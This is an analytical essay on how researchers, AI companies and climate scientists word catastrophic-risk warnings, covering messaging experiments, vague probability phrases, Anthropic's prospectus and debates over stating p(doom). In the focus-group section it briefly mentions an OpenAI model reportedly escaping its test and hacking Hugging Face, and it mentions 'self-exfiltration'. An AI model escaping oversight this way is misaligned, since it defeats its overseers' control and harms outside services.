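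Hoes and Gilardi (2025) varied the message but not the probability in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people in Britain and the United States five headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried people more than catastrophe throughout. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from real harms, but the experiments did not measure trust in the people who issue the warnings.

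In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages on six themes and pick those most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest, though existential risk came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Because people had to rank the messages against each other, the low score shows that extinction motivated them less than unemployment did, not that they resented hearing about it. Three of the four researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public or shape policy on AI, and the study was designed to find the best campaign rather than the most accurate way to describe the risk.

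*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women rated a script moment by moment as they heard it. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's model escaping from its test and hacking Hugging Face, and had a much larger effect on both groups. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

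Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result. But the result fits the objections to Hubinger's post. Forlini and Cantrill had asked for evidence, and an event provides some, unlike another executive's opinion. Participants also supported all six proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate who wants only those rules may not need to mention extinction, with or without a percentage.

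Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked 89 people the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The audience had chosen to come, and everyone attended the same event, so the survey can't separate the effect of a probability from the effect of the event's arguments. A simple experiment could test Axios' suggestion that people outside the laboratories hear 10 per cent as a safety alarm. Researchers would attribute the same warning to the same scientist, giving some readers the number, others a range and others only the words "serious risk", and then ask all of them what they thought the risk was and whether they trusted the scientist.

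### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Vague words can also mislead decision-makers. Early in 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, to assess a CIA plan to land an army of Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. Their report gave the plan a "fair chance" of ultimate success. Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that the phrase meant odds of about three to one against. Kennedy apparently took it as encouragement. About 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs that April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

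If failure would do as much harm as success would do good, an invasion is worth attempting only when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Odds of three to one against mean a 25 per cent chance. Kennedy could have compared that number with the 50 per cent threshold, but he could not have done this with the phrase, which different readers might take to mean anything from 25 to 60 per cent.

The story has become the standard argument for putting numbers in intelligence reports, but it is a little too simple. Gray gave his odds long after the invasion had failed, when any officer would have had reason to remember having doubts. The Joint Chiefs were also judging an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the town of Trinidad, and Kennedy was hearing more optimistic advice from the CIA. Kennedy might have gone ahead even if told the chance of success was 25 per cent, but he would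 have known the risk he was accepting, and his advisers would have had to defend the figure.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues found that probability forecasts became consistently less accurate when rounded to the nearest of the categories that official phrases stand for. They used 888,328 forecasts of world events from a tournament sponsored by American intelligence. The result counts against the sceptics' long-standing argument that the difference between, say, 60 and 65 per cent is meaningless in politics. The loss of accuracy was modest with the seven categories that intelligence agencies recommend and larger with cruder schemes, and the best forecasters lost the most.

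Their main measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. Rounding 6 per cent to 12.5 per cent, the middle of the agencies' "very unlikely" category, adds 0.065² = 0.0042. This is small for one forecast but adds up over thousands.

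For rare catastrophes, the score understates the harm done by vagueness. Stating 1 per cent when the truth is 0.01 per cent adds only 0.0001 to the score. But with 8.2 billion lives at stake, expected deaths are 82 million at 1 per cent and 820,000 at 0.01 per cent, and a government should spend very different amounts to prevent them.

But the study doesn't prove that anyone can tell 1 per cent from 0.01 per cent. Its forecasters could learn from their mistakes because they soon found out whether they were right, but researchers who estimate the chance of extinction never get that feedback. The second digit of their estimates, and perhaps even the first, may contain no information. Even so, a wide range would show a decision-maker how little the researchers know.

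### Schneider's last sentence

Climate scientists have spent decades deciding how much doubt to express in public while opponents waited to quote them. In 1989 Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, told *Discover* magazine that as scientists, he and his colleagues had to include every doubt and caveat. But as human beings they wanted to reduce a dangerous risk, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, with simplified, dramatic statements and little mention of doubts. He called this a double ethical bind. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

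A *Detroit News* editorial that November left out the last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the American Physical Society's newspaper, also left it out and added an invented sentence at the front, in which Schneider advised scientists to consider stretching the truth. Schneider replied that he had said no such thing. Both versions made him seem to recommend giving in to a temptation that he was describing.

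Restoring the last sentence removes the charge that he favoured lying, but not every objection. He had said "we have to" about playing down doubts, and a reader who sees the whole passage can still reasonably wonder how often he had done it. He also hoped to be both effective and honest, but didn't say how.

Schneider later recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books for anyone who wanted the caveats. He also responded to being misquoted by making his field's statements more exact, and co-wrote the guidance that led the IPCC to give its probability words a consistent meaning in its 2001 report. People kept citing the shortened quotation until he died in 2010, but it didn't end his career. He won a MacArthur fellowship in 1992 and went on to advise governments.

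### Least drama

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that climate scientists more often understate than exaggerate, contrary to what Schneider's critics assumed. They compared past projections with what happened. Since 1993, for example, sea level had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year, while the best estimate in the IPCC's 2001 report was less than 2.

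Scientists' caution can lead them to leave a serious risk out of an estimate, as happened with the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, the outcome people had most reason to fear, because scientists couldn't agree on how to model it. The report stated the omission, but a reader who remembered the previous report's maximum of 88 centimetres might well have concluded that the danger had shrunk. An AI researcher could mislead readers in the same way by publishing a careful probability that covers only the accidents he knows how to model.

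Brysse and her colleagues attributed scientists' caution mainly to scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion. Scientists are far more embarrassed by a false alarm than by a danger they were slow to announce. This explanation doesn't depend on hostile journalists, so the work is poor evidence that public attacks make experts cautious, even if it is entirely right that scientists are cautious.

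Whether Brysse and her colleagues are right that scientists underestimate climate change for fear of seeming dramatic depends partly on which projections one picks. The IPCC's 2007 assessment also claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a gross exaggeration that the panel had to withdraw. Its 2013 report noted that 111 of 114 model simulations had shown more surface warming between 1998 and 2012 than thermometers recorded. Brysse and her colleagues acknowledged such over-predictions but thought them less common than under-predictions. Nobody has checked this by compiling a complete list of projections and scoring them all. An estimate can also be too low because scientists didn't understand ice, not because they feared drama. The best evidence for the thesis is the omission of ice flow from the 2007 sea-level projections, since the scientists knew what they were leaving out.

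### Seepage

In *Seepage* (2015), Stephan Lewandowsky, Oreskes and three colleagues made the stronger claim that public attacks change the science itself. They argued that opponents' talking points influence researchers' thinking even while the researchers are rebutting them, and proposed three psychological mechanisms. Scientists called alarmist may play down their findings to avoid fitting the stereotype. Researchers may overestimate how many people share the critics' view because the critics are loud. They may also believe that propaganda works only on other people, and so fail to notice its effect on themselves.

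Their example was the "pause" in global warming, a slower rise in surface temperature after 1998. Opponents of climate policy used it to claim that warming had stopped. Climate scientists knew that it hadn't, but they adopted the word, or the similar "hiatus", and wrote many papers to explain the slowdown. Lewandowsky and his colleagues argued that such fluctuations are ordinary, that earlier ones had no special name, and that scientists had accepted their opponents' description of this one by treating it as a puzzle.

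Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, objected that researchers had studied decade-to-decade variations long before the public argument, and that the slowdown was worth explaining because most models had missed it. In 2016 John Fyfe, Michael Mann and other prominent climate scientists published a paper arguing that the slowdown was real. Opponents of climate policy had attacked Mann for years, so anyone who thinks seepage explains why scientists took the slowdown seriously has to explain why it affected one of the people most practised at resisting those critics.

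The theory is also hard to test. The three mechanisms come from research on other groups of people, and *Seepage* included no experiment on climate scientists. If climate scientists study their critics' favourite question, that counts as seepage, but they might study it because it is interesting. A fair test would compare how scientists write about equally uncertain findings in a field under attack and in one that is not, or how the same scientists write before and after an attack.

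The IPCC strengthened its best-known finding during years of public attacks on its scientists. In 2001 it judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it judged it "extremely likely", meaning more than 95 per cent, that human influence was the main cause. If the attacks did make the field more cautious, they are more likely to have affected what it left out, such as the flow of the ice sheets, than the probabilities it published.

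## Has the AI risk field become vaguer in public?

Brysse and her colleagues compared climate experts' past statements with the later record to look for a bias, and nobody seems to have done the same for AI. No published study appears to count, year by year, how often people who work on AI risk give a probability of catastrophe or say what risk they would accept. The documents suggest that individuals give probabilities at least as openly as they did a few years ago, while their employers rarely do. Companies have also retreated from promises to stop if their systems become too dangerous. Fear of being quoted plays some part in this, but lawyers, competitors and politics probably matter more.

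### What researchers have counted

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counts keywords in 424 web articles and 180 publications from OpenAI, dating from 2015 to 2025. Words about safety and risk were common throughout, with peaks in 2019 and 2023. Keyword counts can't show whether public statements became vaguer, because "AI poses serious risks" and "a 10 per cent risk of extinction by 2036" both count as talk about risk. The study also found that the web articles group concerns about reliability, security and governance under safety, while the academic publications keep some of them separate. So OpenAI is less specific with the public than with specialists, but the finding doesn't show whether the gap has grown.

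Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, came closer to measuring a trend. He coded the sentences of 14 texts that AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025, looking for excessive trust in technology, and found more of it after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. But only four of the texts date from before the launch, and only two writers, Google's Sundar Pichai and the investor Vinod Khosla, have texts in the sample from both before and after it, so much of the shift may reflect a change in who was writing. He also left out tweets and most interviews, where people tend to state a p(doom).

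His most useful finding here is that when executives acknowledge risk, they go on to manage, justify or resolve it in a way that favours more technology. This happens in 13 of the 14 texts. The other, by the investor Marc Andreessen, acknowledges no concerns. Readers learn that a danger exists and that somebody has an answer, but seldom learn the answer's drawbacks.

A better study could record whether a reader can identify the probability, outcome, date and price in each public statement about AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) did something similar with companies' annual reports, separating general remarks about AI from specific ones. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. Only 6.9 per cent of the 2025 reports contained nothing but general remarks, so companies were mostly adding vague language to specific disclosures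 rather than replacing them with it.

### The same people over time

Until somebody does that, the best substitute is to follow individuals. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected statements that the heads of the big AI companies have made since 2014. Elon Musk became more precise. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, told senators in 2023 that there was "some chance – above zero" that it would kill everyone, and in 2024 put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent.

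Sam Altman went the other way. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", which, taken literally, means a probability above 50 per cent. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us". By 2025 he wrote that living through the transition would feel "impressive but manageable", which can't be turned into a probability. But in September 2026, days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was speeding into a frightening phase that people might not control, according to Axios.

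Dario Amodei has estimated the risk at between 10 and 25 per cent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, however, he advised readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both treating doom as inevitable and thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", and he wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. So a researcher who sampled only his essays would think he had no estimate.

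Private surveys offer a rough check on whether people hide their fears in public. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. If experts were hiding their fears, the survey answers should be higher than the public ones, but Hubinger, Musk and Hinton all publicly gave figures well above the median and near the mean. The comparison is weak, because worried people are more likely to speak up and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023.

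The audience for warnings about AI extinction risk seems to have changed more than the people giving them. In September 2026 Axios reported that millions of people had just discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction, at 10 or 20 per cent and sometimes far higher. They could hardly have discovered this if the field had stopped publishing its numbers. Fortune (2026) made a similar point about the idea of extinction itself, which had circulated for years among researchers and on effective altruist forums but had mostly stayed out of the Senate and other places where speakers have careers to protect.

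### One company in seven weeks

Comparing what people said over several years mixes up changes in the technology, the politics and the speaker. Anthropic offers a cleaner comparison because, in the seven weeks between Coxon's resignation and the publication of its share prospectus, different people described the same danger in different settings.

| Who and where | Who holds the belief | Probability | Date |
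|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, on X | "We", and for the figure "I personally" | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Marks, on X | "AI developers" | None | Possibly in the next few years |
| A spokesperson, to the press | The company | None | None |
| The prospectus | Unnamed people inside and outside the company | None in the passages journalists quoted | None |

City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported the spokesperson as saying that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". As the setting becomes more official, the number disappears first, then any mention of the person who believes it. The employer, the month and the evidence were much the same in all four cases, so neither a change of mind nor honest uncertainty can easily explain the difference.

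Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for journalists to "sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. Nobody else can check those conversations, but he had a reasonable claim to be believed about his motives, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Axios' reporters gave him some independent support, writing that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded more and more frightened over months of conversations. But they also called the researchers' warnings vague and impossible to appraise, so they didn't think the candid versions were precise either.

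Coxon accused people of softening their tone, which isn't the same as withholding an estimate. Neither he nor Marks gave a probability, though Marks's post was blunt. Marks prefaced it by saying he was writing in a personal capacity, according to Fortune (2026).

#### Who may speak to journalists

In an online discussion in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave his view of why staff at large companies in general say different things in different places. In his account, a company lets employees go on podcasts or talk to journalists on the record if it trusts them not to say anything that could become a headline like "safety researcher at company A said B". Its communications department often insists on the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. Employees can say alarming things in jargon, because a reporter can do less with "self-exfiltration" than with an AI escaping from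 a data centre. Employees who cause trouble stop getting permission. Carrying on without it could get them fired, whereas an alarming tweet is a much smaller offence.

This is the most direct evidence that fear of being quoted makes public statements vaguer, because the rule is meant to prevent a particular kind of quotation and the jargon is a way around it. It also fits the table, since Hubinger and Marks wrote on their own accounts. But it is one person's account of a corporate practice that he expected to find in most industries. He thought his influence inside the company justified the restriction, though he regretted that viewers might think his interviews covered everything he believed.

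Another researcher in the discussion, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered a vague fear of talking publicly. Even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was afraid of making people angry enough to fire him. Looking back, he often couldn't identify anything specific that had been worth fearing. If his experience is common, staff may be censoring themselves more than their employers require.

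#### The prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus listing what could go wrong. The key sentence in Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), says that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders, and that sufficiently advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported the sentence alongside Amodei's own estimate of 10 to 25 per cent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice", and thought the company was playing down the danger and trying to sound normal.

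Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent. Most of it covers threats to the business other than AI catastrophe, including a quarrel with the Pentagon. Some passages are fairly specific, such as the warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

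A prospectus can reasonably leave out the probability of extinction because that number doesn't help anyone choose between investments. Suppose that, if humanity survives, an Anthropic share would return $1.50 for each dollar invested and a bond $1.10, and that both would return nothing otherwise. The share is then the better investment however likely extinction is.

At a 10 per cent risk: 0.90 × $1.50 = $1.35, against 0.90 × $1.10 = $0.99

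At a 25 per cent risk: 0.75 × $1.50 = $1.13, against 0.75 × $1.10 = $0.83

The share beats the bond by the same proportion whatever the risk. A high risk is a reason to spend the money now, but not to choose one investment over the other. Investors seem to understand this. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), one person said the question doesn't necessarily come up in meetings, and Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even be good for business, since companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

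Lawyers have a different reason. After a disaster short of extinction, survivors could sue, and a company that had published "10 per cent" and gone ahead would be in much the same position as General Motors with Ivey's memo. Viscusi's mock jurors gave larger awards against companies that had done the calculation. Two days after Coxon's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) considered how the lawyers would word that section and included a draft of its own.

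The timing also suggests that Anthropic didn't write the sentence in response to the uproar over Hubinger. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the company had filed confidentially to go public by mid-June, almost three months before his post. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported the wording on 29 September, three weeks after the post. The lawyers may have revised the draft in between, but they would have wanted cautious language anyway.

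### What risk the companies would accept

To judge an AI company, people need to know both how likely its technology is to cause harm and how much risk would make the company stop. Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities a model might develop and what the company will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concluded that these frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

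A company might not want to publish a numerical risk limit because the number can be converted into expected deaths. If it promised to halt when the chance of killing everyone reached 1 in 10,000, a journalist could multiply by 8.2 billion people and report that it would tolerate 820,000 expected deaths. A promise to halt when the risk becomes unacceptable gives the journalist no number to multiply. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger line, and that some of them now made a pause depend on what competitors did. It doesn't show that any company published a numerical limit and later withdrew it.

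The institute wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for now, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its account fits what Anthropic has published. In June the company suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce it. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

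A promise can become weaker without becoming vaguer. A company that once pledged to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and now says it will pause only if they do, has told the public fairly plainly that it would rather run the risk than fall behind. People may dislike the new pledge more than the old one, but they can tell the direction of the trade-off from it, though not how much risk the company would accept. Competition explains this change better than fear of bad headlines does, because a company worried about headlines would have kept the old pledge.

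If anything, people outside the AI companies have become plainer about trade-offs. In 2025 and 2026, MIRI's staff published a book and a draft treaty that say what they would use force to prevent, and Bostrom published tables of the risks at which he would launch superintelligence. Both had already been criticized for similar passages.

### Was it fear of being quoted?

The best-known claim that a scandal changed how people talk comes from William MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). He wrote that after FTX collapsed, the core of the movement adopted a "PR mentality", asking "what is good for EA's brand?" when it should have been asking which ideas were true and important. He thought this had failed even as public relations, and that its main effect was "a withering of EA discourse online". He acknowledged that the months after the collapse were very hard and didn't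 claim to know what the right decisions would have been.

MacAskill was in a good position to notice this, but he didn't measure it, and he was describing how effective altruists protect their movement's name, not how AI researchers word warnings. He did write that a great deal of analysis still goes on, but mostly in person, in private chat channels and in shared documents, which recalls Kahn's 1962 prediction that specialists would withdraw into private discussion. But veterans who now work on AI told him the reason was that they were busy. He also listed sources of hostility that had nothing to do with expected value, such as the left's dislike of billionaires and the technology industry's anger when OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman.

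In 2023, the year after FTX collapsed, safety and risk words peaked in OpenAI's publications, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, which gave no probability. This suggests that the scandal didn't make people quieter about AI, but it doesn't prove it. FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, and the excitement over ChatGPT could easily have hidden any new reluctance.

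Individuals don't fit the theory neatly either. Yudkowsky and Bostrom didn't retreat. Greaves and MacAskill cut a sentence that critics had used against them but kept their thesis. Altman is the most likely example of someone who softened his language after people quoted it, but there are at least two other explanations. In 2023 he asked senators to license AI companies, and by 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, as the Future of Life Institute noted. He described the danger more mildly as his policy position changed, which could be strategy. Or he may have become more hopeful, and then alarmed again in 2026.

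Executives' talk about jobs changed in a similar way. Gizmodo reported that over a few months in 2026 they went from warning that AI would replace workers to presenting it as a helpful colleague, and summed up the change with the quotation "I'm delighted to be wrong about this." Unemployment forecasts don't involve expected-value calculations about extinction, so if companies soften those too, anger from customers and voters is enough to explain some of the softening.

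Companies can also have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that they talk up extinction to draw politicians' attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The nuclear industry never tried this with its own accidents. Companies may hide the danger in some documents and advertise it in others. But if talk of extinction attracts customers, it is odd that Anthropic used its blandest wording in the document it wrote for buyers.

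Uncertainty does not explain vagueness well, because people can express uncertainty by giving a wide range. Uncertainty may still make them reluctant to give a number because they fear readers will mistake it for a measurement, but that explanation is close to the original theory.

### Should they give the number?

Some of the advice to avoid probabilities has come from people who like them. In 2024 a member of the forum LessWrong argued, in what he labelled speculation, that people worried about AI should stop saying "p(doom)" altogether. He wrote that most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone odd, so someone who hears the two together will reject both. He argued that campaigners had persuaded the world to take climate change and nuclear war seriously while leaving the percentages in academic papers. He suggested first getting people used to numbers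 on harmless subjects, such as a 60 per cent chance of coming to a party. For a general audience he recommended sentences like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

Coxon's 2026 thread used nearly the same words, gave no probability and reached far more people than any estimate had. There is no sign that he had read the advice, but the thread's reach is some evidence for it. The thread also showed the advice's disadvantage, because Forlini and others immediately complained that Coxon had told them nothing they could act on.

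With people who understand probability, the same writer advised replacing "doom", which people define differently, with a more exact description of the event. Some readers doubted that plain words would work on everybody else. Opponents answer "it's risky" by pointing out that all technologies are risky, which is hard to counter without saying how risky AI is.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2025 for speaking candidly about extinction. He thought that when people mention it as though it were shameful, listeners pick up on the embarrassment and respond accordingly. People who fear extinction often talk to politicians about something more respectable, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Soares thought this was a serious mistake because it wastes the meeting, confuses anyone trying to understand the situation, and makes people suspect they aren't hearing the real reason.

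Soares, however, wanted researchers to start with what they agree on, that companies are racing to build something they don't understand and shouldn't build, rather than offer more percentages. He had noticed that when an official asks about the risk, researchers who are unsure whether it is nearer 25 or 90 per cent talk about that uncertainty, and the official learns only that they aren't sure. One of his model sentences, "this is your most likely cause of death", is a claim about probability, but most of them express conviction without numbers.

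This works only while the question is whether the race is reckless, since estimates of 25 and 90 per cent give the same answer. When the official asks what to give up, the answer depends on the estimate. By the inequality for airstrikes, someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent would accept up to 50 extra percentage points of nuclear risk to remove it entirely, and someone who puts it at 90 per cent would accept any amount.

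Several people who share Soares's worry thought his advice could backfire. One said it is a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. Another, who put the risk at about 25 per cent, couldn't honestly tell people that everything should stop, because a badly designed halt might make things worse. He drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who were certain that the Shah had to go and gave too little thought to what might follow him.

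They also disagreed about tactics. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the makers of the most powerful models. Soares had wanted its backers to talk openly about extinction. A critic replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't think of anyone who would have switched to supporting it. Soares recalled expecting his approach to make the bill less likely to pass but do more for the public conversation. So they disagreed partly about what the bill was for. A campaigner who wants a law this year has better reasons for restraint than one who wants people to understand the danger.

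MacAskill's reason for candour was more resigned. He argued that effective altruists will be controversial whatever they say, so a bit more controversy does them little harm, and that people who adjust their views to suit an audience end up working on the wrong things. The argument about controversy is less persuasive for someone inside a company. The DeepMind researcher worried that if safety staff caused a scandal, senior managers would see them all as troublemakers and stop listening when it mattered. Hubinger's case is mildly encouraging, because he published his number and seems to have kept his job, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether his managers listen to him less.

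Another participant said that many researchers privately think the situation is unacceptable and would like everyone to stop. They also think a halt is unlikely and could go wrong, and they don't want to campaign for a bad one. When they speak to outsiders, they say only that stopping would be naive and that work should continue with safeguards. They haven't lied, and nobody has misquoted them, but a minister who hears this can't tell that they would stop if they could.
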